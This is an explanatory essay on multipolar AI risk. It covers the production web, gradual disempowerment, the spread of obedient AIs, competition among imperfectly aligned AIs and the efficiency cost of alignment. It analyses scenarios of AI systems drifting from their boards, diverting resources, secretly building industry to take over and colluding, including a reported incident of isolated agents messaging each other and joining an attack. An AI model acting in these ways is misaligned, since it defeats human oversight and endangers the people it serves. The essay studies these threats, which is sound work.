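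Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to keep meeting with their AIs, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between companies. In his view, the AI is following its instructions, although not perfectly.

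Christiano sees an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment, not a borderline case. If the AI also understands that its actions will lead to the board members' deaths, he would consider that a complete failure of alignment.

They disagreed partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and thinks rounding 99.99 percent up to 100 is dangerous. If an AI makes a million decisions and each has a 99.99 percent chance of being acceptable, it will almost certainly make some unacceptable ones, about a hundred on average. That would be a disaster if any of them could not be undone, but most companies survive a hundred bad decisions.

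They also disagreed about costs, and another participant suggested that the diagnosis depends largely on how expensive the board's meetings are. If a small team can check an AI in a couple of days, it is reasonable to call the AI slightly misaligned and to blame competition for the lack of checks. If checking takes a large share of the work that went into training the AI, the problem is that nobody knows how to align it without that much work. In both cases, Alder's board pays an alignment tax by holding the meetings, while Birch's board saves money by cancelling them.

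Christiano thinks that apart from this tax, looking after humans costs very little. If one person saves 95 percent of their income and everyone else saves 99 percent, he estimates that the person's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. On the simplest model, where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third. Critch replied that people who care about human values may gain influence most easily by copying or investing in organisations that care only about power. Christiano asked why those organisations would be better at gaining influence, and Critch did not give an example that satisfied him.

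Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that a few governments could stop the disaster if their AIs were honest with them. At the time, the United States produced over $20 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Their leaders would learn from AI advisers that the current course would kill everyone, themselves included. They could then regulate their companies and accept a large alignment tax while staying ahead of smaller actors. Shulman thinks that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its user would remove most of the risk. He allows that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers.

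Critch was less confident in governments. He put at least a 10 percent chance on two or more cultures loosening their control over technology in response to each other until humanity died out this century. He put only about a 3 percent chance on a single actor taking over the world.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he describes as similar in many ways. Here too, people gradually hand over the economy to machines and eventually lose control of it. Constant monitoring keeps them safe for a while. But Christiano wrote the story to explore what might happen if alignment turns out to be hard.

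Kosoy and Christiano are more convincing than Critch about the production web as he describes it, because it is difficult to explain why a company's AI would let the company's own shareholders die unless it was misaligned. But Critch is right that competition could lead people to use such an AI. Shulman agrees, and says that competitive pressure is the main reason anyone would give a badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. So the production web is most plausible if aligned AI is much less competitive than misaligned AI. If aligned AI were almost as competitive, Birch's board would have little to gain by giving up alignment.

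It is less clear that cheap alignment would also solve the bargaining problem. Kosoy points out that owners of aligned AIs could ask those AIs to design more cooperative successors, and would have good reason to do so if they thought their rivals might do the same. This works only if the first AIs are good enough at designing such successors before anything irreversible happens. In Critch's story of the two countries, both sides' AIs might be aligned with their owners and still recommend instant retaliation because they were bad at predicting where it would lead.

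### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025), which makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI ever tries to seize power, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

Their first premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. Their second is that people keep these systems serving them both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot ignore them for long, even if its constitution allows it to.

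The third premise is that both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over the work. People who lose their wages have less money to spend, so they have less influence over what companies make. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less need to keep its citizens satisfied, and one with automated police has less to fear from them. The fourth premise is that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. For example, a company that profits from keeping users on their screens will get better at it.

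According to the fifth premise, trouble in one system spreads to the others. Wealthy automated companies can use their money to influence laws, and the new laws may make them wealthier. People therefore cannot count on the government to correct the economy, or on public opinion to correct the government. Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that humans could lose influence over all these systems at about the same time. Eventually, people might not even be able to get the resources they need to survive.

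In this story, a ministry's AI that does exactly what the ministry wants may help it ignore the public. Korinek and Balwit would call this a failure of social alignment. Critch's board meetings would not prevent it, because the ministry is satisfied.

Ryan Greenblatt made the best-known objection in a comment on the paper. He is skeptical that this could happen if designers can align individual AIs with their own intentions at little extra cost, and he cites the replies that Kosoy and Christiano gave to Critch. He does worry that AI could help a few humans grab power, but considers that a different problem with different remedies. His objection has some force. People who own shares, can vote and have an honest AI adviser would probably notice that they were losing influence, and they could ask the adviser what to do while they still had the means to act.

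The second premise is also open to doubt. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are often less answerable to their citizens, which fits the premise, but Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, so institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on its people's work. However, Norway still needs its people for almost everything else, and no country has yet had a government that does not need them at all.

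Greenblatt's objection is strongest for people who still have something to bargain with. A worker who has lost her job and owns nothing may have an excellent AI adviser, but it has few resources to work with. Her position depends on whether she can still vote and whether her vote still counts. Aligned AI makes gradual disempowerment easier to resist, but how much easier depends on how widely property and political power are distributed when human labour loses its value.

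### Obedient AIs in many hands

Sharing AI itself widely brings a different danger. The alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that obedient AI could lead to disaster by spreading to too many owners. He expects developers who solve alignment to build AI that follows orders, because the people in charge of it will want that. If AI develops fairly slowly, it will be hard to stop others from building their own, since any pivotal act would be risky or bloody. Obedient AIs would then spread and soon become able to improve themselves.

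At that point, Herd thinks, whoever attacks first will probably win. An owner could order an AI to hide, build its own factories underground or even far from Earth, make itself more intelligent and invent new weapons until it was ready to take over. Because all the owners know this, even a peaceful one has a reason to strike first. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the others, although all would do better if they all cooperated. Players who meet repeatedly can punish betrayal in the next round, but here there may be no next round. Herd thinks the worst outcome would be for the most vicious owners to attack while the decent ones are hoping for peace.

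The chance of such an attack rises with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 1 percent chance per year of ordering one, independently of the others. With nine owners, the number of states with nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent. With fifty owners it is about 39 percent, and with a thousand it is practically certain. Making the AIs more obedient does not reduce these chances, because the attacker's AI is obeying orders.

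The figures include some attacks that would fail because the defence was ready in time. Forty-nine owners who watched for hidden factories and shared what they found might stop an attack by the fiftieth. Herd himself says that a small number of owners with similar values could act together to stop powerful AI from spreading further. He says a coalition could also have its AIs monitor everyone else, perhaps with encryption that protects most people's privacy. He notes that the world has so far survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but only with a handful of participants.

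Herd revised his summary after discussing the post with readers. He came to think that the danger of letting AI spread was so obvious that the first groups to control it would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even a risky one. This makes a world of many obedient AIs less likely, but it does not make the future much safer, because whichever government or company is in front may make a rushed attempt at domination. Herd also says he knows of good arguments that disaster is not inevitable.

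Herd's argument is the hardest of the three to answer with better alignment. The production web scenario requires AIs that fail their owners, and gradual disempowerment becomes easier to resist if ordinary people have loyal AI advisers. Herd's argument requires only one owner with bad intentions and a world where attack is easier than defence. He mostly assumes the second condition, which is doubtful. An AI that builds a secret industrial base needs energy, materials and chips, and a government with equally good AI would be looking for them.

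### What each scenario demands

In *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, compared several ways AI development could go well. Dai pointed out that researchers often have different success stories in mind, and that an AI suited to one may be useless in another.

In two of the stories, one AI or its owner gets far ahead of everyone else. A "sovereign singleton" takes over the world and runs it according to human values without further instructions. A "pivotal tool" carries out a pivotal act and then waits for orders. Either can be inefficient if its lead is long enough. A "research assistant" helps a project that is slightly ahead to extend its lead, so it can give up only a little capability for safety. An "interim quality-of-life improver" is a safe, limited AI that people use while an agreement among the great powers holds back more dangerous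 systems. It can be much less capable than the best AI anyone could build, as long as the agreement holds.

The remaining story, the "corrigible contender", is for a world of many powerful actors. This AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. It has no long-term goals of its own and does what its user wants in the short term, while competing for resources and influence with other users' AIs and with any unaligned ones. It doesn't need a lead over its rivals or a worldwide agreement, but according to Dai, it can't sacrifice any capability for safety. It also relies heavily on its user, so if a rival's AI tricks the user into giving a foolish order, it may well carry out that order.

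Dai does not rate these AIs on bargaining, defence or legitimacy (whether the people affected have good reason to accept who is in control). The ratings for those three criteria, and for the three failure scenarios, follow from the arguments about each case.

| Scenario | Competitiveness | Reliability | Bargaining ability | Defence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Low once it is far ahead | Extremely high, since nobody can correct it later | Low | Low once it dominates | Very high, since it decides for everyone |
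| Pivotal tool | Low outside its one task | Very high during the task | Low | High, since others may resist | Very high, since a few people act for everyone |
| Research assistant | Moderate, enough to keep the lead | High, since its work shapes later AIs | Low | High against theft | Moderate |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Low while the agreement holds | Moderate, since its abilities are limited | High for the governments, low for the AI | High against cheats | High, since the powers must keep consenting |
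| Corrigible contender | Very high | High, though others may help contain a failure | High | High against unaligned rivals | Moderate, since each AI answers to its own user |
| Avoiding the production web | High, unless rules protect careful companies | High, even when boards stop checking | High, so that companies can agree to keep checking | Moderate | Moderate |
| Avoiding gradual disempowerment | Moderate | Moderate | High on behalf of people without wealth | Moderate, mainly against manipulation | Very high, since governments and companies must still answer to people |
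| Surviving the spread of obedient AIs | High, to keep up with an attacker | High | Very high, to form and keep a coalition | Very high | High for whoever does the monitoring |

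## Whether competition among imperfectly aligned AIs makes up for their flaws

Having many powerful actors mostly makes alignment harder, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it could make up for frequent alignment failures. In their thought experiment, each AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned. A single dominant AI would then probably be unaligned, but a hundred surviving AIs would include about ten aligned ones.

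Those ten might be enough to protect people by themselves. If not, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humanity could have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. They tentatively conclude that a world with many AIs is safer. Their argument holds only if the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent, the aligned minority keeps its influence, and the AIs avoid wars that destroy everyone else.

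### Ten aligned AIs out of a hundred

The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers borrow each other's methods. If all hundred AIs come from one training method, they may all be aligned or all be unaligned, and the chance of safety is back to ten percent. A middle case is five families of twenty related models, where each family is aligned or unaligned as a whole. How much this matters depends on how many aligned AIs people need:

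| Aligned AIs needed, out of 100 | Independent chances | Five families of 20 | One method for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| 15 | 7% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 41% | 10% |

If each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', the number of aligned AIs will almost certainly be close to ten. That is enough if people need only five, but if they need twenty, a single dominant AI would give them a better chance. The figure for five families is the same in every row because one aligned family supplies all twenty.

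Nobody knows which row is right. If ten of a hundred AIs are aligned and have a tenth of the world's computing power, they might be able to bargain for people's survival. But their share could shrink if they are less efficient than the other ninety, which could also threaten them or combine against them.

Even if the aligned AIs keep their tenth, whether that is better than a ten percent chance of controlling everything depends partly on what people want. Both give the same share on average, but the guaranteed tenth is better for anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive, since a tenth of the world's resources would be plenty for that.

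Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that war could reverse their conclusion. If the AIs fight for a long time without a winner, bystanders may die even if many of the AIs are aligned. Suppose each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. Such a war would then have to be about 90 percent likely before one dominant AI was safer if people need five aligned AIs, or about 82 percent likely if they need ten. War is therefore a smaller problem for the argument than shared flaws or a weak minority, though the Lag-Attack-Defense model, in which the leading AI attacks as soon as it can, gives little reason to expect peace.

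More variety among AIs would make their chances of being aligned more independent, make it harder for one AI to disable all the others, and give the AIs more to gain from trade. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that developers might then be unable to align them all with the same method. Variety is therefore most useful when nobody has a method they trust. If someone found a method that worked nine times out of ten, it would be better for every developer to use it than to try a hundred different methods that each work one time in ten.

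### Biases that cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) studies a case where none of the AIs has to be aligned. A user has to make a decision and consults several AIs that know things she doesn't. Each AI has its own goals and tries to steer her. She can still do almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI if the AIs' biases balance out.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical AIs, each with a different drug company behind it. Every AI wants patients to get better, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug. Suppose that a patient could take one of three drugs and that each AI adds 0.3 to the value of its company's drug:

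| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the doctor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value to company A's AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value to company B's AI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value to company C's AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of the three AIs | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The AIs of companies B and C both rank the wrong drug first. But each drug has one maker and each maker has an AI, so the average of the three AIs' values is exactly 0.1 above the doctor's own value for every drug, which leaves the doctor's ranking unchanged.

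The general condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' values comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be how much the user values action a when the state of the world is y, which in the example is the patient's illness. Let U₁ to Uₖ be the same for each of k AIs. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

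|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Collina and colleagues call this approximate market alignment, and ε is the alignment error. The set of all weighted averages is the convex hull of the AIs' values, so the condition is that the user's values, shifted by a constant, lie in or near that hull. In the table, each weight is one third, c is −0.1 and ε is zero. Without company C's AI, the smallest possible ε would be 0.075, with a weight of one half on each of the other two AIs. Adding an AI never makes the condition harder to meet, because its weight can be zero.

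### Three guarantees

The doctor doesn't need to know the weights or calculate an average. In the model, each company first fixes how its AI will behave in conversation, as companies do when they train and release an AI. The doctor then finds out how the AIs behave, talks to them and chooses a treatment. The companies are in equilibrium when none can gain by changing only its own AI.

Collina and colleagues show that in any equilibrium, the doctor loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned AI. Any of the companies could switch its AI to perfect advice, but in equilibrium none would gain by switching, so the weighted average of their gains is zero or less. That average is almost the same as the doctor's own gain from the switch, so she can't gain much.

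The guarantee provably holds under each of three sets of assumptions. In one, the doctor talks to all the AIs and makes the best possible use of what they tell her, and a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best action, given everything that she and the AIs know. It then makes no difference which company switches to perfect advice, because she acts on the advice in the same way whichever company it comes from.

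Another version of the theorem allows for a less calculating doctor. She tells the AIs her honest estimate of each treatment's value and usually, but not always, picks the treatment that looks best. A perfectly aligned AI now only has to be able to teach her roughly how good each treatment is. This relies on the assumption that her information and the AIs' overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. The doctor may lose a further amount through her imperfect choices and errors in her estimates.

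That last loss makes the guarantee very weak in practice. By the theorem's formulas, if there are three treatments and the doctor accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, guaranteeing estimates within 0.1 takes about 180 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may reach that accuracy in far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In the remaining version, the doctor tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best. This needs no assumption about who knows what, and it resembles how a hospital might choose a supplier. If only one company's AI gives perfect advice, she will choose it. The weakness is that she could be misled by an AI that serves her well in tests but behaves differently afterwards.

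The companies also have to take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' values add up exactly to hers, so their biases cancel. But suppose each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too, which is as many as he can without losing her trust. The judge then gets 5/3 on average instead of the 2 she could have had, which is no better than if she had ignored both lawyers and convicted everybody.

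### What the experiments found

To test whether flawed AIs can meet the condition, Collina and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while playing an ordinary person. They treated these ratings as the user's values. They then had another model reword the instructions 100 times to create 100 slightly different AIs. The best weighted average of all 100 AIs' ratings had about 52 percent less error than the ratings of the best single AI.

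A repeat of the test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with real people's average ratings as the user's values. The best weighted average had about 71 percent less error than the best single AI, or 75 percent if the weights did not have to add up to 1. The results were similar when the AIs played more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

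The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains Americans' answers to Pew Research opinion surveys and those of nine language models. Collina and colleagues sampled 50 people for each of four sets of questions and tried to match each person's answers with a combination of the models' answers. The best combination came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

These results only partly support the condition. In the ETHICS test, the "person" and the 100 AIs were all the same model with different instructions, so they probably had more in common than a real person has with real AIs. The tests also measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error for any action and state that matters. An average of AIs could match a doctor on nearly every patient and still have a large ε because it was badly wrong about one.

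A simple average with equal weights did poorly. On the film ratings it was worse than the best single AI. This undermines one reason for expecting real markets to meet the condition. Collina and colleagues suggest that developers might all aim at the user's values and miss at random, in which case a simple average of enough AIs would be close to the target. With ten actions and a hundred states, their formula requires about 530 AIs for a 95 percent chance of an error below 0.1. But the 100 AIs evidently shared some of their errors, because if they had missed independently and in random directions, their simple average should easily have beaten any one of them on the film ratings.

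Collina and colleagues also simulated the version in which the user picks one AI, using small tables of values with up to six AIs. Each AI started with the advice that suited it best, and the user picked the AI that was best for her. The AIs she had passed over could then change their advice, but only to something that both they and the user preferred. This continued until no AI changed its advice. The user usually did better than the theorem guarantees and never did worse, though in some of the worst equilibria she got exactly the guaranteed minimum. In most cases, adding a second AI was enough to help her considerably.

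### Many users with different values

A real market has many users, and advice that suits one may not suit another. Collina, Goel and colleagues extend the model to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026). They find that the outcome depends heavily on whether companies can treat users differently. A personalised AI, such as a chatbot that remembers past conversations, can behave differently with each user, while an anonymous AI, such as an open-weight model, behaves the same way with everybody.

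They assume that each company's goals split into separate parts, one for each user, and that some weighted combination of the companies' parts for a given user comes close to her own values. With personalised AIs, every user then does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what all the companies know. If a user is getting bad advice, some company can gain by advising her better, without changing what it tells anyone else.

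With anonymous AIs, the same assumption allows an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. In one version of Collina and colleagues' example, two companies know which of 100 options is correct and two users don't. Each user gets 1 for choosing the correct option and 0.05 for doing nothing. One company gets 0.25 if the first user chooses correctly and 0.75 if the second does nothing. For the other company, the users' roles are swapped. Neither company can inform one user without informing both. A company that revealed the answer would get 0.25 instead of 0.75, so both keep quiet, and each user gets 0.05 instead of 1.

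Anonymous AIs can serve everybody under the stronger assumption that each company's own goals are close to a weighted combination of the users' values, provided the companies can reveal everything they know. But a single new user whom a company wants to keep uninformed can make it stop informing the others. With personalised AIs, existing users keep their guarantees when a new one arrives.

Collina and colleagues tested both assumptions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Combinations of models again matched the groups better than any single model did. Some groups were harder to match than others, and among political groups the very conservative were consistently the hardest. The error under the stronger assumption was 30 to 40 percent larger, and the guarantee multiplies that error by a larger number if no company gives a group much weight.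 With only the best single model, the worst-served group could lose about 14 times the error, so an error of 0.07 would allow a loss of almost 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The multiplier was far larger with a typical model, but adding one or two more models reduced it enormously.

### Shared flaws, collusion and power

Competition can't correct a flaw that all the AIs share. Suppose the best treatment for the doctor's patient is exercise, worth 0.7, but all three companies' AIs value it at only 0.5 because their training data came mostly from research on drugs. Then every weighted average of their values also puts exercise at 0.5. None of the companies has a reason to tell the doctor about exercise, since even the AIs of companies B and C place a higher value, 0.6, on drug A. Adding a fourth drug company's AI might help, but only if its training data were different.

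AIs seem likely to share the same flaws when their developers train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods. Patients get worse treatment if the AIs all favour drugs over other treatments. If the AIs all want more power than people want them to have, every AI on the market may steer its user towards giving AIs that power.

Companies may also make deals. In an equilibrium, no company can gain by acting alone, but several might gain by acting together. Suppose a user's values are 80 percent Alder's and 20 percent Birch's. Honest advice is worth 0.5 to both companies and therefore 0.5 to the user. Misleading advice is worth 0.1 to Alder and 1 to Birch, so it is worth 0.28 to the user. If Birch pays Alder 0.45 to join in misleading her, both companies end up with 0.55 instead of 0.5. The drug companies in the table could not all profit this way, because their weights are equal,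 so their total gain rises and falls with the doctor's.

AIs might also cooperate without their developers' approval. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 AI agents were exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident is not evidence that rival companies' AIs would collude, but it makes it risky to assume that separate AIs will act independently.

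Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised. It assumes that companies find the equilibrium of a very complicated game and that users draw the right conclusions from everything they hear. It also assumes that an AI's behaviour stays fixed after release, which may become less realistic as AIs remember more and change over time. Moreover, competition protects only the user. If she is a fraudster, it will help her commit fraud effectively. Korinek and Balwit would call this direct alignment without social alignment.

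The most important limit is that the AIs in these models only give advice. The doctor writes the prescription, so an AI can influence the patient's treatment only by influencing the doctor. An AI that runs factories or weapons doesn't need anyone to take its advice, and it may be able to stop its user from switching to a competitor. The guarantees therefore apply best to a market in which people still make the decisions. They have little bearing on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's scenario of a hundred superintelligences, where the ten aligned AIs have to hold on to their resources whether or not anyone would choose them over the other ninety.

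## How large an efficiency gap aligned AI can survive

Aligned AIs may start with a fair share of the world's resources and still lose it if unaligned AIs earn more and reinvest what they earn. A simple model in Christiano's Arbital essay gives a rough idea of how inefficient aligned AI can be before the losses become dangerous.

### Efficiency and safety

The model describes each AI system with two numbers, efficiency and safety. Efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system that can do a task divided by the cost of the system being described, so a system that costs ten times as much as the cheapest one has an efficiency of 0.1. Safety is the fraction of the system's output that its user can expect to keep, with the rest going to other ends. Christiano assumes that output is proportional to efficiency, so what the user gets for each dollar is efficiency times safety.

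Suppose Alder and Birch now have these systems:

| | Efficiency | Safety | User keeps | Goes to other ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alder | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two companies do equally well, so Birch has no financial reason to switch to Alder's kind of system. But Birch's system also puts 0.1 into ends that nobody at Birch chose. If the system spends that 0.1 on more computers, they will earn more resources for the same ends.

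A company that considers only its own returns will tolerate an AI system that diverts less than aligned AI's efficiency gap. If the gap shrinks from 10 percent to 1 percent, the company will accept only systems that divert less than 1 percent. Narrowing the gap therefore makes the worst systems unattractive and slows the growth of the others.

Christiano mentions other reasons for using unaligned AI. Some people may share the system's goals, or value the spread of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Others may accept a subsidy from someone who holds such views. A smaller efficiency gap would not dissuade people who want the system's goals to succeed.

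Many futurists expect real systems to have a safety very close to 0 or 1. Christiano says the model can handle this, because a safety of 0.9 can also mean a 90 percent chance that the user keeps everything. The average loss is the same, but people have time to notice a system that steadily diverts 10 percent of its output. They may have no warning if the system instead has a 10 percent chance of taking everything, and if every company uses the same system, all the companies could lose everything at once. The growth calculations below apply to steady losses.

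### How the advantage compounds

Suppose unaligned resources earn a return of u per year, aligned resources earn a, and both sides reinvest everything. Each year, the ratio of unaligned to aligned resources is then multiplied by

(1 + u) / (1 + a).

After ten years, the ratio has changed by this number to the tenth power.

Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply an actor's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade. The lower figure compares the advantage with average economic growth and the higher one with returns on capital. He doesn't give the rates he used, but 4 percent for growth and 10 percent for capital fit well, because ten times those rates is 40 and 100 percent:

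| Reconstruction | From average growth | From returns on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else's annual return | 4% | 10% |
| Unaligned AI's annual return | 40% | 100% |
| Growth of unaligned resources in ten years | 29 times | 1,024 times |
| Growth relative to everyone else | 20 times | 395 times |
| What an unaligned share of 1% becomes | 16% | 80% |
| Time for a 1% share to reach half | 15 years | 8 years |

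If this reconstruction is right, Christiano's figures describe how much unaligned AI's resources grow in absolute terms. Everyone else's resources grow too, so its relative influence grows somewhat less. His conclusion still holds, because even at the lower figure, unaligned AI would go from 1 percent of the world's resources to about a sixth in a decade.

A gap of 10 percent is much less alarming. If unaligned AI earns 5 percent a year and aligned AI earns 4.5 percent, the ratio of unaligned to aligned wealth rises by about 5 percent in a decade. An unaligned share of 1 percent would take more than 900 years to reach half. If unaligned AI instead earns 100 percent a year and aligned AI earns 90 percent, the ratio rises by about 67 percent in a decade, and a 1 percent share reaches half in about 90 years.

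So the same efficiency gap does more damage when growth is faster. The next table shows how many times larger the ratio becomes in ten years, depending on the gap and the most efficient AI's return. It assumes that aligned AI's return falls in proportion to the gap.

| Efficiency gap | Best return 5% a year | Best return 30% a year | Best return 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
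| 10% | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 3.4 | 18 |
| 90% | 1.55 | 10 | 395 |

The bottom row shows a tenfold difference in efficiency. If the best AI earns 5 percent a year, even this difference raises the ratio by just 55 percent in a decade. Christiano's figures of 30 and 1,000 therefore depend on unaligned AI growing far faster than the economy does today. Such fast growth is a reasonable worry, since AI that can do nearly all work might well speed up growth a great deal, but the danger depends on both the efficiency gap and the growth rate.

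Suppose people could tolerate the ratio doubling every ten years, because they expect to fix the problem within a few decades. If the best return is 5 percent, they could accept any gap. If it is 30 percent, they could accept a gap of up to 29 percent, and if it is 100 percent, only up to 13 percent.

These calculations start with some AI already working for its own ends, but the outlook is worse if ordinary companies keep adding to its resources. Suppose every company uses Birch's system, which has a safety of 0.9, and the system invests whatever it diverts. After a decade, unaligned AI would control about 5 percent of all resources at a return of 5 percent a year, and 40 percent at a return of 100 percent a year. An unaligned share that starts at 1 percent and gains nothing from other people's systems grows to only 1.7 percent, even at the higher return. So if the gap is small, the number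 of companies that choose unaligned AI matters more than how quickly existing unaligned AI grows.

### Ten percent and tenfold

Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10 percent efficiency gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. This is a judgement about institutions, which he does not derive from the model. With a modest gap, the most efficient countries could act without a worldwide agreement, and their rules would need to put unsafe projects at only a slight disadvantage. He would be surprised if international agreements could hold back unsafe AI that was many times more efficient, and he compares the difficulty to that of nuclear disarmament.

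The model partly supports this. A government would have to tax unaligned AI's returns at 10 percent to cancel a 10 percent gap, and at 90 percent to cancel a tenfold gap. In the second case, anyone who evaded the tax would earn ten times as much as those who paid. Governments already collect 10 percent taxes on many things, but few 90 percent taxes last long when the taxpayer can move abroad.

But the judgement depends on the timescale. A 10 percent gap is easy to tolerate if growth is slow or someone closes the gap within a decade. If unaligned resources double every year for thirty years, the same gap makes the ratio of unaligned to aligned resources nearly five times larger. Society would then have to do something about unaligned AI, although it would have time to see the problem coming.

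Christiano concludes that research is worth more if it raises the efficiency of aligned AI from 10 to 90 percent than if it raises it from 1 to 10 percent, or from 0.001 to 1 percent. The value of each step depends on how much it improves society's chance of coping with the gap that remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going from 1 to 10 percent efficiency raises this chance from 5 to 15 percent, going from 10 to 90 percent efficiency raises it to 75 percent, and closing the rest of the gap raises it to 85 percent. The middle step then adds 60 percentage points, while the other two add 10 each. A researcher who believed these numbers would look for a good method rather than settle for a barely usable one or hold out for a perfect one.

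Researchers who expect one project to get far ahead have different priorities. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more willing than Christiano to settle for aligned AI that cannot compete with unaligned AI. That fits Yudkowsky's interest in pivotal acts.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano says that people's behaviour, such as how much they invest in safety and whether they can reach agreements, accounts for more of the uncertainty about the outcome than technical research done in advance. But he thinks increasing that research by 10 percent would be very cheap, while a comparable change in people's behaviour would be a huge project.

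Today's gap may be closer to 10 percent than to tenfold. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. But there is no agreed way to measure the gap. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, says that nobody had formally characterised the tax before, and proposes a geometric definition based on how far safety and capability overlap inside a model.

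### The case for demanding competitive alignment

Christiano thinks society could live with 90 percent efficiency, but he asks for more. His 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, describe the aim as taking whatever AI actually works and producing an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient, using a method that keeps working as the ingredients of AI improve. If researchers cannot do this, developers will have an incentive to skimp on alignment and unaligned AI will gain influence. The world will then face a legal and political problem, and how hard it is will depend on how close the researchers got.

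He gave two main reasons that year for holding research to this standard. The more obvious one is that nobody can safely use an uncompetitive method unless others do too. If aligned AI costs much more, the most efficient systems will probably come from whoever will risk catastrophe most, or from people who don't mind unaligned AI. Governments could require everyone to pay for alignment, but Christiano thinks this would be very difficult within one country and even harder between countries, since a country that held back its own AI industry could fall behind a less careful one. He accepts that society will pay something for alignment, and wants researchers to keep the cost low enough that agreement is easy.

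His other reason is that insisting on competitiveness leaves researchers less room to fool themselves. They can tell fairly easily whether a method could be competitive, but it is very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive method will fall short. For example, a method that forbids developers to use some training technique is clearly not competitive in general, because the technique may turn out to be useful. But nobody knows in advance whether giving it up will reduce performance by 2 percent or 90 percent, and a hopeful researcher can easily assume the lower figure.

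This second reason is a good one for choosing what to work on now, but a weaker one for rejecting an uncompetitive method once people can measure how much efficiency it loses. If Alder finds that its method is 4 percent less efficient in practice, it no longer has to guess the size of the gap.

Some costs of alignment, particularly human supervision, also become a larger share of the total as AI gets cheaper. If an AI does a task for $90 and a person checks the work for $10, checking is 10 percent of the total cost. If the AI's price falls to $9 and the person still charges $10, checking is more than half. Christiano expects that in the long run, an efficient system can need only negligible human labour.

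People could save money by checking only the work they understand, but they would still have to decide what to do with the rest. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything they do not understand. If they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them.

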